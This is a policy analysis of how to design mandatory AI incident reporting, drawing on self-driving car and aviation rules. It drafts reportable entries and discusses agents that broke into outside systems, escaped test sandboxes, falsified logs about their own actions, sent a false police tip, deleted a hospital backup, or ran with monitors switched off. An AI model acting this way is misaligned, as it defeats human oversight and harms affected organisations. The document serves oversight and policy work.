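Some schemes classify AI incidents by the technology involved. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that such a scheme, if written before the transformer (the neural network design behind today's chatbots), would now put most incidents under "other". They offer this as an illustration and did not measure it, but it is plausible, because a scheme with headings for face recognition and film recommendations would have no category for an incident involving an agent that files visa applications.

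A missing category does more damage in a list that determines what must be reported than in one used to classify reports already received. An incident filed under "other" is still in the database, and someone can reclassify it later, but if an event matches no entry on a list of reportable events, the authority may never hear of it.

Entries that name a behaviour should last longer than entries that name a technology, which go out of date when the technology does. "An agent leaves the environment its developer assigned to it" would apply to a model of any design, just as "any rejected take-off" applies to both propeller aircraft and jets. But an entry on unauthorised access, which also names a behaviour, would not have covered the visa forms.

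Aviation lists use a catch-all entry to cover events they don't name. An AI list could end with "any other behaviour that defeated a safeguard the developer was relying on". A company would then have to decide whether a safeguard had failed, which is easier than judging how bad the result might have been. But engineers will disagree about what counts as a safeguard, and an authority would find it hard to prove that a company should have used the entry. A catch-all therefore helps mostly with companies that are willing to report.

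An authority can also reserve the power to ask about incidents that are not on its list. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the testing of self-driving cars, and under the rules explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV can request information about any incident involving such a car on a public road. This suits cars because a stranded robotaxi blocks a street and people film it. A similar power over AI incidents could have helped with the Hugging Face breach once Hugging Face had announced it, but not with an escape that only the developer noticed.

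Scheduled revision is the more thorough remedy. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required reports of crashes involving automated driving since 2021. It has amended the requirement three times, most recently in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). That version expires three years after its issue, so the agency has to decide by April 2028 whether to keep it. Three years would be a long interval for AI. SB 53 was less than ten months old when Hugging Face announced a breach that the law's wording didn't cover.

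Each revision of a list makes it harder to compare one year with the next, as Sidhu and colleagues warn. After the 2025 amendment, NHTSA began sorting crashes in its charts by the system switched on before the crash instead of the system fitted to the car. A rise or fall around that date may therefore reflect the new method. An authority can reduce this problem by leaving old entries unchanged when it adds new ones. If it has to reword an entry, it can collect reports under both wordings for a year.

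A general harm test handles new kinds of incident much better than a list of events does, as the biased hiring tool showed. It can still go out of date, because somebody has to choose which harms count, and the European Commission has already added cybersecurity breaches to the four harms in the AI Act. But a list of harms probably goes out of date more slowly than a list of behaviours, because new technology changes how people get hurt more often than it creates new kinds of injury.

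### Companies that redefine the event

For more than ten years, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report every "disengagement", roughly an occasion when a human driver took over from the car. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* applied when the technology failed or when "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to take immediate manual control. *Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the state never defined "safe operation" or "immediate".

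If a delivery van blocks the lane and the test driver takes the wheel, one company might report the takeover, while another might not because it decides the car could have handled the situation. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), some manufacturers left out takeovers they considered unnecessary. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) concludes that the definition of a reportable takeover was too imprecise to produce uniform or complete reports.

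Apple's figures show how much depended on the definition. The first two rows come from AppleInsider's description of a letter Apple sent to the DMV in December 2018, and the last two come from Fortune (2021).

| Period | Miles in autonomous mode | Disengagements reported | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | 24,604 | 76,557 | 0.3 |
| July to November 2018 | 56,135 | 28 | 2,005 |
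| 2019 | 7,544 | 64 | 118 |
| 2020 | 18,805 | 130 | 145 |

Until July 2018, Apple reported every takeover, including those its own policy required at roadworks or when an emergency vehicle approached. From July it reported only "important" disengagements, which might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. This change made the distance between disengagements appear to rise more than 6,000-fold.

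Apple openly explained that it had narrowed its count, and called its earlier reports "over-inclusive". The narrower count may be closer to what the regulation meant by safe operation. But Apple chose it, and the state received two sets of numbers that nobody can compare. The 2019 figure is also hard to interpret. It was 17 times worse than the previous autumn's, more likely because Apple had changed its counting again or moved to harder roads than because the cars had deteriorated that much.

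A company can also improve its figures without redefining anything. Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* quotes Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, who said that a company could "do a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and do its real testing elsewhere. He called comparisons between companies "worse than meaningless" because they reward this.

California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) also said that the reports were not for comparing companies. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, from the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, compared them anyway. It calculated that in 2025 Zoox's cars averaged about 60,700 miles per disengagement, Waymo's about 19,200 and Nuro's 646. Nuro's result looks poor, but the figures don't show that Zoox's cars were three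 times as good as Waymo's, because the companies may have tested on different roads and counted disengagements differently. The reports also left out driving under commercial permits.

Some activity fell outside the definition. Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026) reports that Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year running. From July of that year, it ran a ride service around San Francisco in which human drivers used its "Full Self-Driving" software. Despite its name, the software only assists the driver, who must stay attentive throughout. The disengagement rules did not cover driver assistance, so the state received no count of how often Tesla's drivers had to take over.

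Reuters does not suggest that Tesla designed the service to avoid reporting. Staying outside the system also has a disadvantage, because under the rules the DMV was then proposing, a company would need 50,000 logged test miles before it could apply to test without a safety driver. Companies therefore have a reason to log miles, and with them any reportable events. SB 53 and the RAISE Act create no such incentive, because neither requires a permit to release a model. The federal crash order solves the problem more simply by covering driver assistance too, so a serious crash in Tesla's ride service would be reportable under it.

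In 2026 the DMV abolished disengagement reports, accepting manufacturers' argument that drivers often take over for routine reasons unrelated to safety. The manufacturers had an obvious interest in the change, but independent critics had also disliked disengagements as a measure. The old rule had also become unclear. In explaining the change, the department described the rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", which is broader than the regulation's wording.

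The new rules replace disengagements with three kinds of event:

- a test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably
- a driverless car becomes immobilised
- a car in autonomous mode brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more

Companies must also report their miles every month and send the state the crash reports they file with NHTSA. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* confirms that the department has adopted the rules and is phasing them in. The new monthly reports start 120 days after the rules take effect.

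The braking entry is the hardest to reinterpret, because the car's computer can detect the event and nobody has to decide whether safety required it. A company could still tune its cars to brake just below the threshold, which would usually be harmless but would be dangerous when a child runs into the road. The entry on malfunctions is easier to reinterpret, because the company decides whether the driver was reacting to a fault or just being careful. Apple's change of method in 2018 depended on a similar judgement.

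Precise entries can also tell the authority less about each event. An earlier draft of the DMV's rules would have made companies explain the causes of every hard-braking event. The DMV dropped this because someone would have had to review each event by hand. It now gets figures it can compare, but has to ask the company to find out why a car braked.

Under a harm test, a company can't easily redefine a death, but it has far more freedom to decide whether an injury was "serious" or whether its system caused the injury. Outsiders may never see that decision, whereas Apple's change of method was visible in its figures.

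### More reports than anyone can read

Harmless events can far outnumber accidents. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* cites an analysis of California's testing programme that covered 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes, or about 1,300 disengagements for every crash. An analyst who tried to read about them all would spend nearly all their time on disengagements like those that Apple later stopped counting.

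NHTSA's Standing General Order bases reporting on crashes instead. A crash is reportable only if an automated system was on at any point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death, so this definition is largely a harm test. But the order sorts crashes by facts that anyone at the scene can see, such as an inflated air bag, and doesn't require companies to judge how serious a crash was.

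| What happened in the crash | Systems covered | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital for treatment, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an air bag inflated | Automated driving and driver assistance | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle had to be towed away | Automated driving only | Within 5 days |
| Other property damage, probably above $1,000 | Automated driving only | By the 15th of the next month |
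| Other property damage of $1,000 or less, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Automated driving only | By the 15th of the next month |

If another driver rolls into the back of a stationary robotaxi and causes $600 of damage to its bumper, the robotaxi's operator doesn't have to report the crash. If the robotaxi rolls into the other car and causes the same damage, the operator has to report it by the middle of the next month. The exemption thus removes only minor crashes that are unlikely to reveal a fault in the automated system.

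The $1,000 threshold was new in 2025, according to ASA, a trade association for car repairers, though ASA's summary omits the exceptions for vehicles that hit something or crash alone. Companies also got more time to report serious crashes. In 2021 they had to do so within a day, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021). Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes the amendment as significantly easing some duties but keeping the order's basic structure.

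NHTSA says the changes in its amendment "maintain the safety benefits of reporting while reducing unnecessary burdens", but it gives no example of a dangerous fault that analysts had missed among trivial reports. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the amendment was part of a federal programme that was also meant to speed up the development of self-driving cars in the United States. The amendment therefore shows how a regulator can reduce the number of reports, but not that analysts had missed anything important because there were too many.

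Fewer reports are not necessarily more informative. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the federal data can contain duplicate and unverified reports, and that some companies learn more about their crashes than others. To limit duplicates, the order allows one company to report for every company responsible for a vehicle.

A more basic gap is that companies must report crashes but not how far their cars drive. Without the mileage, nobody can calculate how often most companies' cars crash, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group, explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. California's monthly mileage reports should help fill this gap for driving in the state. An AI authority would need similar figures on how much agents are used.

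A list can use the same two-deadline method. If an agent breaks into another company's systems, the developer could have a few days to send a full account. If an agent tries to open a blocked address and fails, a line in a monthly spreadsheet would be enough. Software can produce most of that spreadsheet, and analysts can look for changes in the totals without reading every line.

A harm test usually produces fewer reports than a list. NHTSA's experience suggests that a harm test still needs thresholds once a technology is common enough for minor harm to happen every day.

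### One flaw, many conversations

Suppose an update causes a chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose of a common painkiller in one of every 10,000 conversations about the drug. If people have three million such conversations a month, the chatbot will give about 300 dangerous answers each month. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure like this is one incident or many.

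If one flaw led a chatbot to give 300 dangerous answers a month, counting each answer as an incident would bring the authority 300 nearly identical reports a month. It would receive only one report if the flaw were counted instead, and that report would look the same whether the chatbot had given 300 dangerous answers or 30,000.

Aviation rarely faces this problem on such a scale. When two captains reject take-offs because of the same type of sensor, their reports still describe different aircraft, crews and runways, and the second report may help explain the first. A chatbot's answers all come from the same model, so the 300th report would add almost nothing about the cause, though the total number of reports would show how many people were at risk.

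A sensible compromise is one report for each flaw, with a monthly update on how many times it has occurred and in how many conversations. The federal crash order already requires something similar, since companies must update a five-day report when they learn something materially new, such as that an injury was worse than it first seemed. The count for a chatbot will often be an estimate, because the developer can't check millions of conversations by hand. The range may be wide. In the estimate for chatbots and self-harm, the upper end was 11 times the lower end.

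Filing one report for several answers works only if the developer knows that they share a cause. At first it may have just four complaints, two about painkillers, one about insulin and one about an antidepressant. If it files four reports and later finds a single flaw behind them, it can merge them. Wrongly combining unrelated problems is harder to discover and more convenient for the company, which could keep adding new problems to an old report as a "known issue". A rule could guard against this by requiring separate reports until the developer has identified a common cause, and a new report if the flaw returns after a fix.

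A harm test has the same difficulty. If the chatbot's advice puts 40 people in hospital, the developer has to decide whether that is one serious incident or 40. Small harms are a greater problem. If 5,000 people each feel sick for a day, no single case is serious, so a test that considers each case separately will never require a report. SB 53's single-incident limit has a similar effect on catastrophes.

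### Whether mandatory reports discourage voluntary ones

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, argued against broad mandatory reporting in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026). The Forum lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These are among the companies that a long list of reportable behaviours would affect most, and agents from three of them were involved in the break-outs. The Forum therefore has a strong interest in a narrow reporting trigger, although its argument may still be right.

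The Forum argues that companies share sensitive information only when they trust that it won't be used against them. If telling a competitor about a near miss can create a duty to tell a regulator, it says, companies will "rationally limit what they share". It concludes that voluntary channels are generally better for near misses and precursors, and that mandatory reports should cover only incidents above a defined threshold. It adds that too many trivial reports could hide the serious ones.

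The Forum runs its own voluntary channel. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to steal them, and dangerous capabilities. They may use this information only for safety and security. The Forum says the sharing has already led to concrete improvements, but gives no details. So far members have shared only with one another, and the Forum is still exploring what it might share with governments. If companies reported precursors only through this channel, the authority might never learn of them.

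The Forum gives no example of a voluntary scheme that shrank because a mandatory one grew. European aviation suggests that the two can coexist, since every airline there has a voluntary system alongside a long mandatory list. This evidence is limited, because nobody knows how many voluntary reports there would have been without the list. Aviation also protects the individuals who report, while the Forum's members are companies worried about lawsuits and competitors.

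Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, because the companies themselves file the reports. The federal order requires them to report crashes but not mileage. According to IIHS, Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and other companies do not. Waymo has a good crash record, so it has more reason than most to publish. Goedicke and colleagues concluded from California's vague reports that companies "will not be forthcoming with any data that is not specifically required of them". On this evidence, an authority that relied on voluntary reports would hear mainly from companies with good results.

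Goedicke and colleagues do support one part of the Forum's case. They suspect that companies wrote vaguely because anyone could read the reports. Many of Waymo's reports described an "unwanted movement of the vehicle that was undesirable under the circumstances", which is useless to an analyst. But this is a reason to keep some details confidential, as SB 53 already does, not to require fewer reports.

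If the Forum is right, a narrow trigger should leave companies more willing to volunteer information. SB 53's trigger is very narrow, and the results in 2026 were mixed. Anthropic volunteered the visa episode, but OpenAI was slow to tell Australia about the Medicare portal, and Google was slow to tell the public about Gemini. The companies may have been more open with each other in private.

The Forum's most specific worry, that sharing information could create a duty to report, is reasonable and easy to fix. NHTSA's order exempts a company from reporting a crash that it knows about only from another company's report. An AI law could do the same for events that a developer learns of through a sharing forum. The developer whose model was involved would still have to report, even if it had already told the forum.

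The Forum also wants definitions "specific enough to be consistently applied". A short list of precursors could meet that standard at least as well as a harm test. "An agent connected to the internet from an environment that its developer had designated as offline" leaves less room for interpretation than "serious harm to property".

A harm test avoids the conflict that the Forum describes because it leaves precursors outside the mandatory system, but it can discourage reporting in another way. A company that files a report under a harm test acknowledges that somebody may have been hurt, and its lawyers will want to avoid putting that in writing. A report of a harmless escape carries much less legal risk. A harm test also gives companies a reason not to look for harm.

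NHTSA deals with this last problem through a broad definition of "notice". The five days start when a company receives any information about a reportable crash, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. Penalties for late or untruthful reports can reach $27,874 per violation per day. The definition works well for crashes because police officers, passengers and tow-truck drivers see them, but it would do much less for harms that nobody has noticed.

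## Drafting a list of reportable AI behaviours

A list of reportable AI behaviours can start from several documents that appeared in 2026, most of them after that summer's break-outs. None is law, and only some name particular behaviours.

### Proposals from researchers and from OpenAI

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations, two of which would widen what must be reported. One would require reports of near misses, and the other would cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The best-known break-outs happened in tests and did little harm, so a law with only one of these changes could still miss a similar one. Neither recommendation specifies what counts as a near miss, so lawmakers would still have to list the events or write a general description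 of them.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, come closer to a list. They propose eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. One criterion names three events that call for immediate escalation, whether or not anyone has come to harm:

- a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
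- a model's weights leave the developer's control
- the developer loses control of a model

The precedent is a World Health Organization rule that requires governments to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues justify such entries by three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the harm that follows. These strict conditions suit alerts to other governments, but a national list could include less serious events. If an engineer forgets to switch a monitor back on, irreversible harm is unlikely, but a regulator may still want to know how often this happens.

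Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two for a lesser alert and three for no international response. The three included an alleged plot to make the poison ricin, and one of the two alerts was for misbehaviour by an autonomous agent. Under the criteria, weapons assistance and loss of control both lead to immediate escalation, so the plot cannot have counted as the first, nor the agent's misbehaviour as the second. Those classifications may have been right on the facts, but they show how much the meaning of a phrase like "loss of control" depends on the judgement of the person applying it.

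OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 in August. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, which it had once opposed. OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This wording names a behaviour and adds a risk condition. It would cover break-ins like OpenAI's own, but not the visa applications, where the model bypassed no security controls, or a faked log that misled only the developer.

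*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is mainly about how to implement SB 53 as it stands. Its summary names no new behaviours, but it says that California must decide how to triage information about incidents and ensure that the government hears enough about serious ones. Ziosi and colleagues also describe a dilemma for anyone drafting a list now, because acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. One of the report's writers has since joined the California office that receives SB 53 reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which must comply with the law.

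### The federal definition of a control incident

The most developed definition of a control incident comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The document sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents. A control incident occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that ensure human oversight. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

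This general test refers to an event instead of a harm. The agencies rely on the operator's own limits, while WHO's definition of an incident relies on usual medical care. They advise operators to spell out these limits in each agent's instructions. Their examples include unauthorised payments, unauthorised contact with outsiders and unauthorised movement of physical machinery.

However, the definition also covers "implicit" limits, which people can dispute afterwards, and it doesn't say which actions are "significant". The agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and leave common scores for future work. Two developers could follow the advice in good faith and still produce counts that nobody can compare, as happened with disengagements.

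The word "uninstructed" causes a different problem. It excludes actions that an attacker directed, so the agencies don't treat it as primarily a control incident when an agent sends money to a stranger because of instructions hidden on a web page. This distinction is useful for studying causes, but in a reporting trigger it would require the developer to work out why the agent acted before knowing whether to report, and finding the hidden text might take weeks. Aviation rules avoid this by requiring a report of every stall warning and leaving the cause to be investigated later.

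Johnson (2026) notes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the ten practices are voluntary. One of them is to notify the government, and Hoefer writes that the document gives developers channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

### What the White House asks of developers

The White House has used much stronger language. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as part of a self-regulatory approach. In October, the visa applications prompted the first action of the Super Intelligence Force, the president's AI task force, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force said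 developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its leaders also said "delayed notification" would not be tolerated.

A statement like this does not create a legal duty. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force discussed no new laws or rules. It put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (in which a user gets a model to ignore its rules) and other problems. The planned system would therefore cover more than the agencies' definition, which excludes misbehaviour directed by an attacker. Public accounts of the system include no definition of an incident, no deadline in hours and no penalty.

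By mid-November Michael was still working on reporting protocols with the companies. The task force had moved from threats to incentives. It advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reports, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's news page. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the task force discussed getting critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks. That would be a different duty, because a hospital or power company would report as the victim.

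The task force's 120-day schedule runs until about mid-February 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord's signers have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. A developer that kept quiet about an incident today would be defying the White House, which few companies would do lightly, but it would probably not be breaking any federal reporting law.

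| | Status | Does it name behaviours? | Harm or risk threshold | Does it cover tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Proposal | Not in its recommendations | A near miss is enough | Yes |
| Gomez and colleagues | Proposal | Three events, plus general criteria | None for the three events; mainly severity and cross-border spread for the rest | Mainly concerned with models in use |
| OpenAI's request | Proposal | One kind of conduct | It could compromise confidential information | Yes |
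| Ziosi and colleagues | Proposals for implementing a law | Works with SB 53's entries | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary guidance | Only as examples | "Significant", but no harm needed | Yes |
| White House task force | Political demand | Broad categories, such as hacks and jailbreaks | None announced | Yes, since a test prompted it |

### Four draft entries

None of these documents contains wording as plain as "Any rejected take-off". The table below gives illustrative draft wording for four AI behaviours, each beside the most similar entry in the European list for airline captains. The developer would have the duty to report.

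| Behaviour | Nearest aviation entry | Draft wording |
|---|---|---|
| Access to an outside system without permission | "Discovery of a stowaway" | An agent gets past a login or other access control on another organisation's system, using no credentials that anyone gave it for that system |
| Acting outside the test environment | Straying from the intended track by more than a set distance | During a test, an agent contacts, connects to or changes anything outside the environment that its developer defined in writing beforehand |
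| False statements about its own actions | Faulty instruments that give "misleading indications to the crew" | A model's report or log shows that it obeyed a limit on its actions, but a separate record shows that it did not |
| A safety control found switched off | Failed emergency equipment, if this endangered someone or could have | A monitor, access limit or shutdown mechanism required by the developer's safety plan is off while a model is running |

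**Access to an outside system.** The draft makes it reportable when an agent breaks into an outside system, whatever its reason, just as a captain must report a stowaway whatever the person's reason for boarding. The draft also leaves out OpenAI's condition about confidential information, so a break-in to a portal that holds only statistics is clearly reportable.

The developer would need a record of the agent's network traffic and the credentials it received. It may also need to hear from the other organisation, which can see the intrusion but often can't tell whose agent it was. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways to attribute agents' actions, and NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to give affected outsiders a way to send them reports.

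If a clinic accidentally leaves its patient database on the internet without a password and an agent copies it, the entry wrongly omits the case because the agent did not get past an access control. Dropping that requirement and covering all access that the owner had not agreed to would fix the omission, but it would also cover every shopping agent that logs in to a customer's account on a website whose terms forbid automated visitors.

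**Acting outside the test environment.** This entry requires a boundary defined before the test, just as a flight crew can deviate only from a track set before the flight. The evidence is the written definition of that boundary and a log of everything that crossed it. Following the federal practices would produce most of this evidence, since they recommend limiting an agent's network access to approved addresses where possible and sending any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway.

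The entry covers the visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. But it also wrongly covers cases where an agent downloads a routine update for a public software library from an address an engineer forgot to approve. A line in a monthly spreadsheet would be enough for such cases.

A developer could also define the environment as "the internet", so that nothing an agent did online would be outside it. Airlines have less freedom to do this, because air traffic controllers also know where an aircraft is supposed to be. A law could stop developers from doing this by treating any real organisation's system as outside the environment unless that organisation had agreed to take part.

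Unlike SB 53's deception entry, this draft's entry on false statements only requires the developer to check whether the model's account of what it did disagrees with a record the model did not write. The developer also needs the original instruction. Nobody has to decide whether the model meant to mislead, just as a captain reports a misleading instrument without having to determine the cause.

If the definition of a reportable event ignores intent, it will include honest mistakes. For example, an agent told not to change anything in the payroll folder might edit a payroll file through a shortcut in another folder, then report that it left payroll alone. If a company's agents finish a million tasks a day and make such a mistake in one task in 10,000, there would be 100 reportable events a day. The drafter could require prompt individual reports only where the broken limit protected security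 or human oversight, and monthly totals for the rest. Someone would then have to sort the limits into these two groups, but the developer could do this when it writes them.

The entry on safety controls applies regardless of who or what switched a control off. For example, an engineer may have disabled a monitor during maintenance and forgotten to turn it back on, which is useful for other developers to know. The company needs a list of the controls that should be running and a record of when each one was on.

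The draft drops aviation's condition about danger, much as HSE proposes to do for divers' equipment. Danger is especially hard to judge when a monitor is absent, because the record that would show what the model did is missing. Without the condition, the entry also covers a two-minute restart, so the drafter may want to set a minimum duration.

The draft wrongly omits the case of a monitor that is switched on but doesn't work. If a software update stopped the monitor from receiving data from half the company's machines, its status would still be "on" for months. Adding "or not working properly" would cover this case, but engineers would then have to agree on what "properly" means. A more precise rule would require regular checks with a known test signal and make a failed check reportable. NIST, NSA and CISA already include validating monitors among their ten practices.

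### Behaviour provoked in a safety test

Safety researchers try to make models misbehave so that they find weaknesses in tests rather than in customers' systems. The hardest choice in drafting a list is probably whether to include the misbehaviour they provoke.

Without an exemption for test results, the easiest way for a developer to file fewer reports would be to test less. Suppose one developer runs 10,000 tests designed to provoke false statements and gets 300, while a competitor runs 100 tests and gets five. The first would file 300 reports and the second five, even though the second developer's model made false statements at a higher rate (5% against 3%).

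A blanket exemption for tests would exclude the Hugging Face breach, the visa applications and Gemini's entry into three companies' systems. It would also give companies a reason to call almost any internal use of a model a test.

Existing texts differ on which behaviour in tests is reportable. SB 53 exempts only deception, and only in tests designed to provoke it. NIST, NSA and CISA expressly include evaluations but exclude instructed actions. Their approach works well for the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had told its agents to hack but not to leave the sandbox. It is less clear how it applies to a test that only tempts a model, for example by giving it a goal most easily reached by breaking a rule.

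One possible rule exempts provoked behaviour from reporting if a plan written before the test named that behaviour and all its effects stayed inside the test environment.

| Event | Named in the plan? | Effects stayed inside? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model misreports its actions in a test designed to provoke this | Yes | Yes | Exempt |
| A model falsifies a log during an ordinary test of programming skill | No | Yes | Reportable |
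| Agents told to hack a practice target break into a real company | Only for the practice target | No | Reportable |
| A model dared to escape a sealed system goes on to reach the wider internet | Only the first escape | No | Reportable |

The last case resembles Anthropic's April experiment with Mythos. If the researcher had planned the first escape and put a second barrier around it, the escape would have been exempt from reporting as long as the model stayed inside the second barrier.

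A company could get around the rule by writing a plan that names every kind of misbehaviour, so the law would have to require a specific description and a reliable date. The rule could also discourage realistic tests. A test that uses real websites may reveal more than one that uses imitations, but it is also more likely to produce a reportable event. Regulators could limit this effect by not penalising developers for events they report from tests, unless the developers were reckless.

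The exemption could also hide an important change. Suppose a new model gives false accounts of its actions in 40% of tests, up from 2% for the previous model. Every case would be exempt, so the authority would not learn of the increase. Developers could instead report every quarter how many tests of each kind they ran and how often the behaviour appeared. The company with 10,000 tests would then report 3% and its competitor 5%. These percentages would not rank the companies fairly, because one company's tests may be harder, but they would reveal a large change within one company.

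Training is even harder to write rules for. A model may attempt a huge number of practice tasks and can misbehave in many of them before training corrects it. Nobody planned the individual failures, so the exemption would not apply, but reporting each one separately would be useless. It makes sense to require individual reports only when the effects reach outside the training environment or someone finds a safety control switched off, and to require totals for everything else.

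### A layered design

A law doesn't have to rely on a list alone. One option has four layers:

1. **A list.** It would contain the four entries above and perhaps one for copied model weights. Developers would have 72 hours to report, as pilots do, without assessing the harm.
2. **A catch-all entry.** This would cover any other behaviour that defeated a safeguard the developer was relying on, such as an agent that pays a supplier without the human approval it was supposed to get.
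3. **A harm test.** The biased hiring tool and the student's suicide would fall under this layer, since neither involves a listed behaviour. The deadline could be 15 days because the facts take longer to establish.
4. **A voluntary channel.** An engineer might use it after noticing that a new model leaves awkward details out of its summaries, although no single summary is false.

The harm test could use numerical thresholds instead of the word "serious". Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's rules on technology failures at financial companies. These consider, among other things, whether an incident affected more than 10% of users or more than 100,000 clients, lasted more than 24 hours, or cost more than €100,000. A drafter could use such thresholds for lost data or interrupted services, though they are less suited to injuries.

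Even four layers miss some incidents. The agent that deleted a hospital's backup did not break into any system, was not being tested and made no false statement. The hospital recovered by evening, so the harm test doesn't apply, and the catch-all may not apply either because the backup was the hospital's safeguard, not the developer's. The developer would learn of the deletion only if the hospital told it, and even then would probably have no duty to report it. Adding a fifth behaviour, deleting data without permission, would cover this case, but adding one after every unexpected incident would eventually make the list long.

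The deadlines also depend on detection. Hoefer recounts that the model in the Philadelphia case sent its false tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened only the time between detection and notifying the police, and most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew.

### Objections to the layers

More triggers would mean more legal work for developers, who would have to check each odd event against a list, a catch-all and a harm test, possibly in several jurisdictions with different wording. Still, this work would fall mainly on a handful of large developers if the law kept SB 53's scope. A company could also report an awkward incident through the voluntary channel and later argue that it had told the authority, so the law would need to state that a voluntary report does not replace a mandatory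 one.

The authority might be unable to use the reports it receives. Staff at California's emergency services office, for example, would have to tell a forgotten monitor from the start of something serious. An authority could begin with a list of two or three entries and add others once it can handle the reports. It would miss some events at first, but it could also miss them if it had a backlog of unread reports.

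If reporting depends on a company's records, companies that keep poor records benefit because they have less to report. A developer with no independent log of its agents' actions, for example, would have no false statements to report, because it would have nothing to compare the agents' statements with. GovAI recommends that lawmakers specify which data developers must preserve, and the draft entry on false statements would hardly work without such a requirement. The requirement would also cause disputes, because detailed logs cost money to store and may contain customers' private information.

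Developers also fear that reports will be used against them, which is part of the Frontier Model Forum's case for keeping near-miss reporting voluntary. Hoefer notes that a candid report may reveal what a company knew and when, which would help plaintiffs and prosecutors as much as engineers. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and honestly. Piloting seems right, since nobody yet knows how much protection AI companies would need before they reported more. The protection would have to cover only the report, not the event. Otherwise the clinic whose records an agent copied might lose its right to sue because the developer had reported the incident.

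Gomez and colleagues object that reporting laws are designed for separate events, while some harms from AI are continuous, a problem that applies to all four layers. They cite OpenAI's figure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If that number triggers a report, it does so every week, and the reports soon stop being informative, but without a report the authority never learns about one of the largest harms on record.

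One proposal is to adapt the approach of banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. A chatbot developer would report when conversations that suggest a risk to the user became abnormally frequent or more severe. This would first require agreed categories. OpenAI counts users who show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic counts conversations with the potential to "disempower" the user, and these categories only partly overlap.
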